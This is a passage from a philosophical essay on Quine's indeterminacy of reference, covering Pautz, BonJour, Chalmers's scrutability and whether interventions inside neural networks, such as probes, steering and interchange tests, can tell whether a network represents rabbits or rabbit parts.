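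However, Kriegel's theory does not narrow down the candidates enough in the rabbit case. A rabbit has the power to produce a certain response in someone watching it, but so do the sum of its undetached parts and the rabbit without its liver. Having the mind also track the resulting state does not help, because what the first state tracks is still left open for the same reason. The theory might explain why tracking matters to reference without settling which of these things the watcher is tracking.

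Pautz also argues that tracking leaves experience itself indeterminate. He imagines a planet where every object is black or white on the outside and contains a smaller object that nobody can reach. Black objects contain red ones and white objects contain green ones, and a very fast chemical process keeps the inner colour matched to the outer one. When an inhabitant looks at a black object, the visual system tracks the outer black in one sense and the inner red in another, very similar sense. If the physical facts do not determine which kind of tracking makes up awareness, it is indeterminate whether the object looks black or red. Pautz leaves open whether thought and language can be radically indeterminate, but he thinks it makes no sense to say this about how things look.

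This example resembles Quine's puzzle because the outer black and the inner red always occur together, as a rabbit and its undetached parts do. If experience consists in tracking, a physicalist has to answer a similar question about experience before using experience to answer Quine's.

One way out is to separate what an experience is like from what it represents. The brain alone could determine that an experience is reddish, while the surroundings determine which property it represents. Mendelovici objects that a brain in a vat, fed misleading stimulation by a computer, is plainly mistaken about something, even if its connections with the computer make its thoughts true. She argues that phenomenal character must therefore represent the world in a more basic way, and that the brain is mistaken because reality does not conform to that character. Papineau, in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz,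 and Byrne*, shares the intuition that the brain is mistaken but doubts that this failure to conform explains the mistake. Either way, a physicalist who holds that the surroundings alone determine what an experience represents can no longer say that experience helps to settle reference.

### Physicalists who deny that the link is knowable a priori

Other physicalists say that we should not expect to see why a physical relation constitutes awareness. They think the physical facts necessitate the facts about experience and content, but that nobody could work out the connection by reasoning alone, just as people had to discover by experiment that water is H2O. Scott Soames holds a view of this kind about what people believe and mean. If the view is correct, failing to derive a speaker's referents from the physical facts does not show that those facts leave the referents open.

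On this view, conscious awareness could be one of the two kinds of tracking on Pautz's planet. The inhabitant's experience would then be determinately blackish, for example, even though no amount of reflection would have revealed this.

Lewis uses naturalness to choose between interpretations, and Horgan and Graham ask why it should have any bearing on reference. Pautz defends Lewis by saying that reference just is a relation that involves naturalness, and that identities in general have no explanation. A physicalist can likewise say that awareness just is a physical relation, so Pautz cannot object merely that this identity has no explanation.

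Pautz's better objection is that the two kinds of tracking are almost the same, whereas being aware of a colour is very different from not being aware of it. He finds it arbitrary that one kind of tracking should give someone an experience of black and a reason to believe that something black is there, while the other gives neither. A physicalist could reply that small physical differences sometimes have large effects, as when water freezes after cooling by a fraction of a degree. But physics explains why water freezes, and this kind of physicalist has no comparable explanation of awareness.

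Pautz also argues that anyone who holds that physical facts fix content should at least sketch how they select one content over another, and he takes the long record of failed attempts as a reason to doubt that anyone can. This demand seems fair in the rabbit case. The claim that the connection between physical facts and content is necessary but not knowable by reasoning alone is equally consistent with the physical facts fixing the referent as rabbits, fixing it as sums of rabbit parts, or fixing no particular referent.

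The appeal to experience therefore gives physicalists a possible answer to Putnam, who can ask why one relation between words and things should count rather than another. But the appeal only restates Quine's problem, because they still have to explain why a person stands in that relation to the rabbit and not to the other things in the same place.

### Sensory evidence and the best interpretation

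Phenomenal functionalism, Pautz's own theory, instead treats experience as evidence that helps determine which interpretation of a person is best. The current version, in Pautz's 2021 paper, distinguishes beliefs a creature can have without language from those that require it.

Suppose that Karl, who has no language, sees a rock flying towards his head and ducks. On one interpretation, he believes the rock is coming and does not want it to hit him. On another, he believes the rock is moving away, wants it to hit him, and thinks that ducking will magically make it turn round. Both explain why he ducks, but the second makes him needlessly irrational, because seeing the rock approach gives him a reason to believe that it is approaching, and wanting a rock to hit one's head is unreasonable.

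Pautz generalises this into what he calls a best systems theory. Karl has a belief or desire if all the best interpretations assign it to him, given his experiences and his dispositions to act. The best interpretations make him as rational as possible overall, in responding to his evidence and in acting on his beliefs and desires. They do not have to make him perfectly rational, so someone who regularly acts against the evidence can count as having irrational beliefs.

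"Interpretation" here means an assignment of beliefs and desires, which does not require an interpreter. Kriegel explains unconscious states by what an ideal interpreter would ascribe to a person. Pautz objects that there could be creatures with beliefs who gave off rays that destroyed any interpreter about to learn of them. Pautz's own theory avoids this problem, but he admitted in 2013 that it needs a fuller account of what makes an interpretation best.

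The theory also depends on facts about experience that it does not reduce to anything else. Karl's experiences present him with colours, shapes and movements, but not with anything as a tomato or as edible. Pautz thinks that Karl's brain determines what these experiences present, but that being conscious of a shape is not a causal or tracking relation. He takes no position on whether the link between brain and experience is a law of nature, in which case he gives up dependence, as dualists do, or a necessary truth, in which case he gives up openness.

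Williams defended a fully physicalist theory of the same general kind in a 2020 book. On this theory, Karl's evidence is whatever his perceptual states have the biological function of tracking. Pautz's planet of black and white objects is a problem for the theory, which leaves open what the evidence is in that case.

### Numbers, rabbits and rabbit parts

In 2007 Williams also described a reinterpretation on which all thought and language is about arithmetic. Even "That is square", said while looking at a tile, becomes a statement about numbers. The Löwenheim-Skolem theorem allows this reading, since the objects of a countable model can be whole numbers. Pautz excludes it by appealing to evidence. Seeing a square tile is a good reason to believe that something square is there, but generally not to believe a statement of arithmetic. If Karl had only arithmetical beliefs, nearly all of them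 would be unrelated to his evidence. This is a good answer, though a causal theorist could also exclude the arithmetical reading, since numbers do not cause anyone to say "That is square".

The theory also deals well with the simplest reading in terms of rabbit parts. Pautz describes Karl repeatedly laying out three shells and stringing them into a necklace. Karl's experience gives him a reason to believe there are three shells, and this belief explains what he does. Similarly, if Karl sees three rabbits and fetches three sacks, the best interpretation is that he believes there are three rabbits. If he believed instead that there were exactly three undetached rabbit parts, he would be ignoring most of the ears and feet in front of him.

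The tailless part of a rabbit is a harder case, but experience still helps. Karl sees something whose outline includes a tail, which the tailless part lacks. An interpreter could say Karl believes that a tailless part is there and belongs to something with the outline he sees. But his experience more directly supports a belief about the thing with that outline.

That answer does not work for the sum of the rabbit's parts, which has the same outline, colour and movement as the rabbit. In another of Pautz's examples, a hidden mechanism makes Karl wave his arms whenever there are exactly 167 shells in front of him. Perhaps he believes that there are 167 and likes to wave at that number, or perhaps he wrongly believes that there are 168 and likes to wave at 168. His experience does not favour either number, so Pautz concludes that neither interpretation is best and that Karl has no determinate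 belief about the exact number. The same reasoning suggests that if Karl's experience supports the rabbit and the sum of its parts equally well, he has no determinate belief about which of them is there.

Pautz also appeals to the idea that evidence gives people more reason to believe natural contents than contrived ones. He defines a "friend*" as someone who counts as a friend in nearly all possible situations but not in some very remote ones. Karl's experience gives him more reason to believe that someone is a friend than a friend*, just as seeing many green emeralds gives him more reason to believe that all emeralds are green than that they are all grue. The same preference for natural contents would probably favour the whole rabbit over the rabbit without its liver.

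"All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" have different implications for emeralds that nobody has yet seen, so it matters which of them Karl believes. But "A rabbit is there" and "The sum of a rabbit's undetached parts is there" are always either both true or both false, and anyone with a reason to believe one has a reason to believe the other. On this theory, the rabbit could still be the referent if it were clearly more natural than the sum of its parts. But Lewis, from whom Pautz takes the idea, conceded that undetached rabbit parts seem almost as eligible as rabbits to be referents.

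Language might remove some of the remaining indeterminacy. Pautz suggests that before people had language, it may have been indeterminate whether a thirsty person wanted water itself or anything that looked and behaved like it. The word "water" could then have become determinate because people were disposed to apply it to whatever had the same underlying nature as the stuff in rivers and rain. Similarly, people who say that a rabbit is still the same rabbit after losing an ear seem to be talking about the animal rather than the sum of its original parts. A follower of Quine will answer that "the same" could mean "part of the life of the same animal", which would make the sentence true of successive sums as well. Pautz can say that this meaning is less natural than identity, but then naturalness excludes the sum, rather than anything the speaker experiences.

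## No fact about reference versus a fact that cannot be found out

If Karl's experience equally supports taking him to be thinking of the rabbit or of the sum of its parts, then even someone who knew everything Karl had seen and done might be unable to say which he had in mind. Perhaps there is a fact about what Karl was thinking and that person has missed it, or perhaps there is no such fact.

### A coin, a cloud and "gavagai"

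A body of evidence leaves a question epistemically underdetermined when there may be a fact that answers it but the evidence does not show which answer is right. A question is metaphysically inscrutable when no fact makes one answer right and its rivals wrong. Nimtz defines this second idea precisely for reference. An interpretation of a language is correct if it is compatible with all the facts that determine what the language's expressions mean. Reference is indeterminate if every language has indefinitely many correct interpretations that are fundamentally different.

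New evidence can remove underdetermination but not metaphysical inscrutability, because if there is no right answer, no evidence will reveal one. A right answer may still exist, however, even if no evidence could reveal it.

Suppose a coin falls in a dark room and someone melts it down before anyone looks. Nobody will ever know how it landed, but it landed one way or the other, and a complete record of its particles' positions would show which.

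A cloud thins out gradually, and it is unclear whether some droplets at its edge belong to it. On a common view, someone who knew every droplet's position and every fact about how people use the word "cloud" would have nothing left to discover. But some philosophers hold an epistemic theory of vagueness, on which the cloud has an exact boundary that nobody can locate. We would fail to find an edge if either theory were true, so the failure does not show which is right.

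Clouds also bear directly on reference, because many slightly different collections of droplets have an equal claim to be the same cloud. Peter Unger called this the problem of the many. McGee (2005) argues in *Inscrutability and its Discontents* that both this problem and Quine's arguments show that reference is inscrutable. The same problem arises for a moulting rabbit, since nothing seems to settle whether a loose hair is still part of the animal. But the candidates for being the rabbit differ by only a few hairs, so a person could accept this much indeterminacy and still reject Quine's stranger candidates.

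A linguist who first hears "gavagai" doesn't know what the word refers to, and knows nothing about the speaker's brain or childhood. Searle would say that there is a fact about what the word refers to and that the speaker knows it. Quine thought there was no such fact, so learning about the speaker's brain and childhood would not reveal a right answer. The linguist's ignorance is compatible with both views.

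### What it means to say there is no fact

Scott Soames interprets Quine more radically. Soames argues that if no sentence of the form "The native uses 'gavagai' to refer to such-and-such" is true, then the native does not refer to anything. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, so nobody ever refers to anything. Soames thinks this makes Quine's position self-undermining, because it also implies that nobody ever asserts anything, and Quine could not assert that without making it false.

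Byrne (2023), in *Soames on Quine and Davidson*, replies that it is a misreading to take Quine to say that "rabbit" does not refer to rabbits, since that would be a fact about what the word refers to. Quine should therefore accept neither the sentence "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" nor its negation, just as someone who thinks there is no fact about whether a droplet is part of a cloud will not say that it lies outside the cloud. Byrne does not find this position any easier to believe. Quine still could not accept "Sometimes someone asserts something", but if he succeeded in asserting that we should not accept that sentence, it would be true.

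### The Martian who knows all the physics

In *What Is It Like to Be a Human (Instead of a Bat)?*, BonJour imagines a Martian scientist who learns every physical fact about human beings, including the causes and effects of each brain state. The Martian monitors BonJour's brain while he looks at a green lawn and later at a red fire engine. Its senses differ from ours, but it already knows both colours, perhaps because it experiences them when it hears music. BonJour even supposes that God tells the Martian that these are the two colours he experienced, but not which he experienced first.

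The Martian can now form two hypotheses. Either the first brain state is an experience of green and the second an experience of red, or the reverse. BonJour argues that all the Martian's physical knowledge is compatible with both. Since only one is true, he concludes that the Martian does not know all the facts and that physicalism is false.

This setup improves on Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. Paul Churchland objected that when Mary leaves the room, she may gain an ability or a new way of representing colour, but no new fact. The Martian can already think about both colours but lacks the fact about which one goes with which brain state.

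BonJour holds that the argument applies just as well to the contents of thoughts. In a version adapted to Quine's puzzle, the Martian wonders whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to their tailless parts. Two features of the colour case do not carry over to this version.

God's hint assumes that one hypothesis is true and the other false. That seems harmless for colours, because BonJour can hardly doubt that the lawn and the fire engine looked different to him in a definite way. But telling the Martian that exactly one hypothesis about "gavagai" is true would assume that Quine is wrong. Without the hint, the Martian might fail only because there is no fact about what the word refers to.

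The colour case also concerns what BonJour takes to be an intrinsic property, one that a person has regardless of anything else. He accepts that someone could know every physical fact about an object without knowing that it is a chair, because being a chair depends on human purposes. He replies that experiencing green does not depend on other things in this way. Reference very often does, since a word may refer to rabbits partly because of the rabbits around its speakers. The Martian therefore needs to know about the fields, the animals and the history of the language as well as the brain, just as an engineer who has read every number inside a neural network may still need to know how people trained it. It is less obvious that a perfect reasoner with all these facts would fail to work out what a word refers to.

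### The missing premise

Suppose the Martian has all these facts and still fails. To reach a conclusion about what the physical facts settle, the argument has to continue like this:

1. The Martian knows all the physical facts and reasons perfectly, but cannot tell whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to their tailless parts.
2. So nobody can work out the answer from the physical facts by reasoning alone.
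3. If the physical facts settled the answer, a perfect reasoner could work it out from them by reasoning alone.
4. So the physical facts do not settle the answer.

The argument depends on its third step. BonJour defends a version of this step by saying that a complete physical account of human beings must include the truth about their mental states, and that it can do so only through logic and definitions. Physicalists who compare the case with water and H2O reject this. They can say that the Martian already knows the fact under a physical description but does not recognise it as a fact about experience or thought. BonJour agrees that people can describe one object, such as Venus, in two ways without realising it, but he does not think this helps the physicalist.

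Even the fourth step does not establish metaphysical inscrutability without the further premise that only physical facts could be relevant. Quine accepted that premise and concluded that there is no right answer. BonJour is confident that there is one, so he concludes that some facts are not physical.

Soames finds a related gap in an argument often attributed to Quine. Its first premise is that if translation is determinate, the physical truths determine it. Its second is that they do not, and it concludes that translation is indeterminate. If "determine" means "necessitate", a physicalist will accept the first premise, but nothing supports the second. If it means "imply by reasoning alone", the second premise is plausible, but there is no reason to accept the first. Quine distrusted both notions. On a definition he could accept, the physical truths determine whatever follows from them together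 with true principles linking physics to other subjects. Soames argues that this definition is too weak for Quine's purpose, because translation would then count as determinate.

Byrne doubts that this was Quine's argument, because it would make almost everything indeterminate. Soames says that nobody could deduce "I own a blue car" from physics, because nobody can define cars or ownership in physical terms. The same reasoning would then show that there is no fact about who owns a car, so it doesn't identify a problem specific to meaning. This objection also applies to the Martian, whose failure would be more significant if a perfect reasoner could work out who owns the car but not what "gavagai" refers to.

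### Chalmers's base

In *Constructing the World*, Chalmers (2012) argues that an ideal reasoner could work out ordinary truths, such as who owns a car. He starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea of an intellect that knows the position of everything and all the forces of nature, and is uncertain of nothing. A truth is scrutable from a base if an ideal reasoner could work it out given that base. Chalmers's central thesis, A Priori Scrutability, is that every truth is scrutable from some one limited base without further observation.

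Scrutability does not require definitions. Philosophers have failed to find a definition of "knowledge" that fits every case, but people who hear a detailed description of a case can usually say whether the person in it knows something or just guessed correctly. Chalmers thinks an ideal reasoner could likewise tell from a detailed description whether something is a car or a rabbit, so Soames's point about missing definitions does not refute him.

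The base must use only a few families of expressions. Chalmers says that fewer than ten would be ideal and more than a hundred would be pushing it. He also excludes tricks such as coding every truth into a single number. The base he favours is called PQTI, after its four parts:

- P, the physical truths, including the laws of physics and truths about larger objects in physical terms;
- Q, the phenomenal truths, about what it is like to be in each conscious state;
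- T, a "that's all" clause, which says roughly that the world contains nothing more than the rest of the base implies;
- I, the indexical truths, which tell the reasoner who and where they are and what time it is.

The "that's all" clause is there because a list of everything physical and phenomenal would not by itself rule out ghosts.

*Review of David Chalmers's Constructing the World* (deRosset 2015) describes the cosmoscope, an imaginary machine that Chalmers uses to illustrate the thesis. It shows its user the matter in any region at any scale, calculates what would happen in other circumstances, and gives the user's place and time. It can also give the user an imagined experience just like any person's at any moment. A user could find the blue car, follow the sale and watch how everyone treats the buyer.

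### From what words refer to, to which sentences are true

Chalmers formulates scrutability in terms of truth, though a formulation in terms of reference might seem more natural. On that formulation, once we know enough about the world, we can know what our words refer to. For example, someone who knows the composition and distribution of the stuff in rivers can conclude that "water" refers to H2O. In the slides *Concepts and the Scrutability of Truth*, Chalmers gives two reasons for using truth instead. First, it is unclear what knowing a word's referent amounts to, while knowing whether a sentence is true is a clearer notion. Second, it is unclear, and perhaps indeterminate, what sort of thing words such as "number" and "symphony" refer to. Chalmers thinks this indeterminacy will affect the truth of only a few odd sentences, such as "Two is a set of sets". He discusses Quine's thesis in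 the second excursus of the book.

This change protects his thesis from permutation arguments. Richard (2020) reassigns the German words for cats and dogs to undetached parts of those animals. A cosmoscope user who sees a cat running can still know that the German sentence "A cat is running" is true without deciding whether its noun refers to cats or to their undetached parts. Reference could therefore be inscrutable in Quine's sense even if every ordinary truth were scrutable in Chalmers's.

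An English speaker can accept "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" without using the cosmoscope. On McGee's disquotational view of reference for one's own language, such sentences are true but convey very little information. A better test is to ask in English about somebody else's word, such as whether the native's "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to their tailless parts. The two answers remain distinct even if our own words are open to reinterpretation.

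If A Priori Scrutability is true, an ideal reasoner who knows PQTI can find the answer to this question, if there is one. Chalmers applies the thesis to determinate truths, to allow for vague words. He also extends it to indeterminacy, so the reasoner can work out when a sentence is determinately neither true nor false. The reasoner would therefore discover either what "gavagai" refers to or that nothing settles it, unless it is borderline whether anything does. For such a reasoner, epistemic underdetermination would not be a separate possibility from there being no fact about reference.

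### Whether the physical truths are enough

Suppose first that the reasoner has only the physical truths, the "that's all" clause and the indexical truths. Someone who agrees with Lewis will say that these are enough to work out what the word refers to. The physical truths include how people use the word, what causes them to use it and how the candidates differ in naturalness. If reflection on the concept of reference shows that a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use, the reasoner can work out which candidate that is. But the answer would be determinate only if rabbits are clearly more natural than the other candidates.

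Kripke's puzzle about "plus" suggests another gap, because the same dispositions could belong to someone who means addition but makes mistakes with large numbers or to someone who means a deviant function and calculates it perfectly. In his discussion of reference magnets, Chalmers suggests that what the speaker ought to infer might distinguish the two. But he also counts normative truths among the hard cases for scrutability. If reference depends on what people ought to infer, the base must either include those norms or allow the reasoner to derive them.

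DeRosset raises a further difficulty about words for whatever best plays a certain role. Suppose temperature is whatever best explains thermometer readings, sensations of heat and so on. The motion of molecules seems to do this, but perhaps an undetected non-physical fluid usually links the motion to its effects and plays the role better. The physical truths include nothing about such a fluid. The "that's all" clause rules out ghosts because "There are ghosts" is a positive statement, one that no addition to the world could make false. The clause doesn't rule out the fluid in the same way, because "There is a fluid that usually links motion to its effects" is not positive. Adding enough matter without the fluid would make the link unusual. Scientists dismiss the fluid because the world is simpler without it, but deRosset doubts that Chalmers has shown how to derive that simplicity from PQTI.

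A theory on which a word refers to the best candidate has the same form, because adding a better candidate to the world could change the referent. DeRosset acknowledges that a different "that's all" clause might solve the problem. But it would not answer Quine, because his rival interpretations do not require anything undetected, as the rabbit and its tailless part are both in plain view.

### Whether adding experience helps

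Chalmers denies that the phenomenal truths (Q) are scrutable from the physical ones, since reasoning about particles never seems to reveal what it is like to see red. Polger points out that the question of physicalism then becomes, for Chalmers, whether Q is scrutable in a special way from the rest of the base. If it were, an ideal reasoner could work out Q without being given it.

If Q does add something, the cosmoscope might help with "gavagai". A user could have an experience just like the native's when thinking of a gavagai, and compare it with the experience of thinking "rabbit". Two speakers can't ordinarily make this comparison, because neither has the other's experience. But a perfect match would show only that the thoughts feel the same. To conclude that they have the same content, the user would also have to know, by reasoning alone, that the determination thesis is true.

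The way Q describes experience matters too. If Q includes the statement that the native has the experience of thinking of a rabbit, the base already contains the answer. Chalmers wants to exclude ordinary words for natural kinds, such as "kangaroo", from the base, so Q would have to describe the feel of the thought without mentioning rabbits. Defenders of cognitive phenomenology have not supplied such a description. If each thought has a feel that we can specify only by stating the thought's content, Q becomes a list of what everybody is thinking, and deriving a thought's content from Q is trivial.

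If experience anchors only a few basic concepts, as Chalmers suspects, Q would help the reasoner understand the native's concepts of colour and perhaps shape, but it would not include a special feel for each animal. Whether that is enough to show that the native's word refers to rabbits rather than to one of the rival candidates depends on how much the native's inferences can add.

Combining the two kinds of truth also raises a logical problem. Leuenberger (2017), in *Scrutability and the Problem of Cross-Family Quantification*, argues that Chalmers's strategy has trouble with statements that generalise across families of expressions, and that one solution is to assume that the fundamental structure of the world lacks certain symmetries. Symmetry could matter if, for example, two physically indistinguishable speakers lived in the two halves of a perfectly symmetrical world, and one had an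 experience that the other lacked. Nobody could tell which speaker had it from a list of physical truths and a separate list of experiences. Laws linking brains to experiences would not help either, because the brains are alike.

### If neither base is enough

Even if a linguist with a cosmoscope concludes that "gavagai" refers to rabbits, the conclusion might depend on something the linguist already believed. *The Frontloading Argument* (Heck 2018) examines how Chalmers tries to eliminate this dependence. If someone needs background knowledge E to get from PQTI to a truth M, Chalmers moves E into the assumptions. The person can then know by reasoning alone that if PQTI and E are true, so is M.

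Heck objects that E may involve the same sort of concepts as M, in which case the base has grown to include them. This is a serious worry about "gavagai", because Quine's linguist relies on the assumption that the natives, like us, have a short word for whole rabbits, which is already a claim about what their words refer to.

Chalmers replies that anything knowable of the relevant kind can be known from introspection and perceived qualities such as shape and colour, which PQTI already covers. Heck argues that if this principle is strong enough to support the argument, it and the other premises already imply A Priori Scrutability, so moving E into the assumptions adds nothing. Applied to the linguist, the principle would mean that shapes, colours and experiences are enough to justify the assumption about short words. Quine would deny that anything justifies that assumption as a claim of fact,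 so the principle cannot be used against him without independent support.

If the reasoner cannot answer the question from PQTI, Chalmers's framework leaves three options. One could say, as Quine does, that the question has no determinate answer, or one could idealise the reasoner further. One could also add truths about reference or thought to the base, which would suit primitivists. Physicalists of Soames's kind can instead reject A Priori Scrutability, and then the Martian's failure does not count against them.

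For each of these theories, the table shows what each body of evidence settles about whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to something else in the same place.

| Theory | Behaviour | All physical facts | Physical and phenomenal facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quine's | When whole sentences are true, but not the referent | Nothing more about the referent | Nothing more about the referent |
| Lewis's | Not the referent | The referent, if one candidate is clearly the most natural | Nothing more about the referent |
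| Physicalism without A Priori Scrutability | Not the referent | The referent, though reasoning alone cannot reveal it | Nothing more about the referent |
| Pautz's | Not the referent | The referent only so far as they also fix experience | Most rivals excluded; the rabbit and the sum of its parts differ only if one is more natural |
| Graham, Horgan and Tienson's | Not the referent | Not the referent | The referent |
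| Primitivism | Not the referent | Not the referent | Not the referent, unless basic facts about thought are added |

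## Whether interventions inside a neural network can separate rabbits from rabbit parts

Researchers who study artificial neural networks know nearly as much about them as BonJour's imaginary Martian, who knows every physical fact about a person, knows about that person. An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, come from training on examples. The numbers the units take on during a run are called activations. Researchers can read every weight and activation. They can also intervene by changing some activations to see how later layers and the output change.

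Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this research with radical interpretation, the project of working out from scratch what someone believes, wants and means. Quine and Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. In 1974 Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person, though he admitted that nobody could gather them in practice. Chalmers proposes a computational version, in which the interpreter starts with a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and works out what the network represents as true and what its goals are. To avoid assuming that a network has a mind, he uses a broad notion of representation, on which even a thermostat represents the temperature. We can therefore ask whether an internal state is about rabbits without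 first deciding whether the network has experiences.

### How researchers assign content to internal states

According to Chalmers, most theories of what internal states represent rely on one or both of two principles. The first is the information principle, that a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as during training. The second is the use principle, that a state represents what it directs later processing and behaviour towards.

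Probes rely on the information principle. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a feature from a network's activations. To test whether a layer encodes cats, for example, they show the network pictures with and without cats and train the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. But a probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so researchers often add an intervention. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, and their probes could read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activations so that a black piece read as white, the network made moves that were legal on the altered board.

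Steering, which amplifies a pattern of activation, relies on the use principle. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues found a pattern in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the input mentioned or showed the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model's responses constantly mentioned the bridge.

An interchange intervention is more precise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines it as running a network on a base input while fixing some of its internal variables to the values they would have had on a different source input. The rest of the network runs as usual. A hypothesis about what those variables do predicts the output.

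Each method compares cases that have a feature with cases that lack it, so it can't separate two features that always occur together. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis 2024) likens image classifiers to Quine's linguist. A classifier that has only seen wolves in snow may apply the label "wolf" to snow. This ambiguity comes from the training pictures, so researchers can remove it by adding pictures of wolves on grass and of snow without wolves. No added picture could separate rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because every picture that shows a rabbit also shows its undetached parts. A probe that detects one therefore detects the other. Steering a language model until it talks about rabbits does not help either, because the model's word "rabbit" is open to the same reinterpretations as ours.

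### A network that counts rabbits

Interventions can still vary how a network responds to parts while the picture stays the same. Suppose a network looks at pictures of a field and prints the number of rabbits. To keep the numbers small, suppose again that a rabbit has only seven parts, and that every training picture shows all seven. The network's early units each respond to one part of one animal. At least two designs would then print the right answer:

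- A whole-counter groups the signals that come from the same body and counts the groups.
- A part-counter adds up all the signals and divides by seven.

If there are two rabbits, the whole-counter reaches an internal total of 2 and the part-counter a total of 14, but both print "2".

A simple interchange intervention does not distinguish a network that counts rabbits from one that counts rabbit parts. If researchers copy the internal total from a run on three rabbits into a run on one rabbit, both networks print "3". This shows where each network stores its total, but not what it is counting.

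Researchers need to intervene before the network computes the total. They can show it two rabbits and switch off seven of the fourteen part signals by copying in the values those units take when the field is empty, but the result depends on which seven they choose.

| Signals switched off | Whole-counter prints | Part-counter prints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| All seven from one rabbit | 1 | 1 |
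| Four from one rabbit and three from the other | 2 | 1 |

In the last case, signals from both bodies remain, so the whole-counter still counts two groups. The part-counter has seven signals left and prints "1". If the network prints "2", its total depends on the number of bodies, not the number of parts. This is evidence against the simplest part reading, that the total represents the number of undetached rabbit parts in the field. That reading would not explain why the choice of signals matters.

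A follower of Quine can answer that the network counts parts but treats two parts as the same if they belong to the same rabbit. The whole-counter's grouping step computes whether two parts belong to the same rabbit. Researchers could test this reading by looking at what information the network keeps after grouping.

Suppose the network watches a film in which a brown rabbit and a white rabbit pass each other behind a bush, and then reports where each animal's ears, feet and tail are. Researchers find one internal state for each animal and swap the two states while the rabbits are out of sight. If the network then reports all the brown rabbit's parts where the white rabbit's parts are, and vice versa, it used a single state to track each whole animal. If it had tracked the parts separately, swapping the states for the ears would have changed only its reports about ears.

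This result would count against taking the tag to stand for an ear, since the tag is no more closely connected with the ear than with the foot. It would also count against a momentary stage, because the network uses one tag throughout the film, though a defender of stages could say that the tag stands for a series of them. The experiment does not rule out that the tag stands for the sum of the rabbit's parts, since that sum also goes behind the bush as one thing. Wynn could not make this kind of swap in the infants who watched her dolls.

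### Grouping in networks trained on photographs

Real networks do have something like the grouping step. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, studied networks that divide a picture into small square patches. They trained probes to predict from two patches' activations whether the patches belonged to the same object. The best result, on the network DINOv2-Large, was 90.2 per cent correct, compared with 72.6 per cent for always answering "different". In a network trained to fill in missing patches, the best score was only 76.3 per cent, so the ability seems to depend on the kind of training.

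The probe detects which individual object a patch belongs to, not only what kind of object it is. In a picture of two identical red cars, the network's middle layers increasingly distinguished one from the other, although later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together. When Li and colleagues shuffled the grouping signal among the patches, a score for how well the system outlined individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. When they supplied the correct grouping instead, the score rose to 37.0 per cent. They caution that this does not establish that grouping causes better performance.

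A single accuracy figure is also not enough to describe the grouping, which weakens with distance. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) found that, in one set of photographs, the probability that the probe would link two patches of the same object fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. Accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5 per cent for the smallest objects but only 61.6 per cent for the largest. The network may therefore group the patches of a rabbit that fills the frame less reliably than those of a distant rabbit. But the probe linked a part, such as the handle of a mug, to the whole mug as readily as it linked two patches within the mug, so the network does not seem to treat the part as a separate object.

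These results make a whole-counter more plausible, but the signal they describe is a relation between patches. It can be read as marking patches that belong to one rabbit, or as marking rabbit parts that belong together, which is what Quine's translator needs "same" to mean. To decide between these readings, researchers would have to find out whether the network then uses a single state for each object, as in the experiment with the tags.

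### One network, many explanations

The rabbit-counting example assumes that researchers can tell which computation a network performs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search very thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In this network, they found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that each computed the function perfectly without the rest. On average, each circuit's units could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways.

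They also worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms for XOR and looking for each one in the network. Both fitted perfectly, meaning that every interchange intervention had the effect the algorithm predicted, and there were 159 such fits in total. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but adding more than about four functions did not reduce it further.

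Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To look for an algorithm in a network, researchers choose a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. If the map can be as complicated as they like, under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so the activations contain all the information about the input. A complicated enough map can use that information to make the interventions come out as the algorithm predicts.

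In practice such maps fit even networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues took an algorithm that completes sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the right name, and trained a map to align it with language models whose weights were still random. The models' outputs under intervention matched the algorithm's predictions 100 per cent of the time.

If the theorem's assumptions hold, a researcher who allowed maps of this kind could find a whole-counting algorithm in a part-counter. The test with seven signals would not rule this out, because on a complicated map, switching off seven units might not correspond to removing seven parts. The evidence from the rabbit-counter therefore depends on restricting which maps are allowed.

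There are some reasonable ways to restrict the maps. Researchers can require a map to work on new cases, since a map that Sutter and colleagues tested had low accuracy on names absent from its training data. Linear maps, which only rotate the space of activations, followed the model's real ability more closely as training progressed, though the researchers could not justify preferring them on principle. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that a method for learning causal structure recovers a correct high-level model if the network's causal structure is low-rank, which is plausible when many units do similar jobs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats agreement under intervention as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation.

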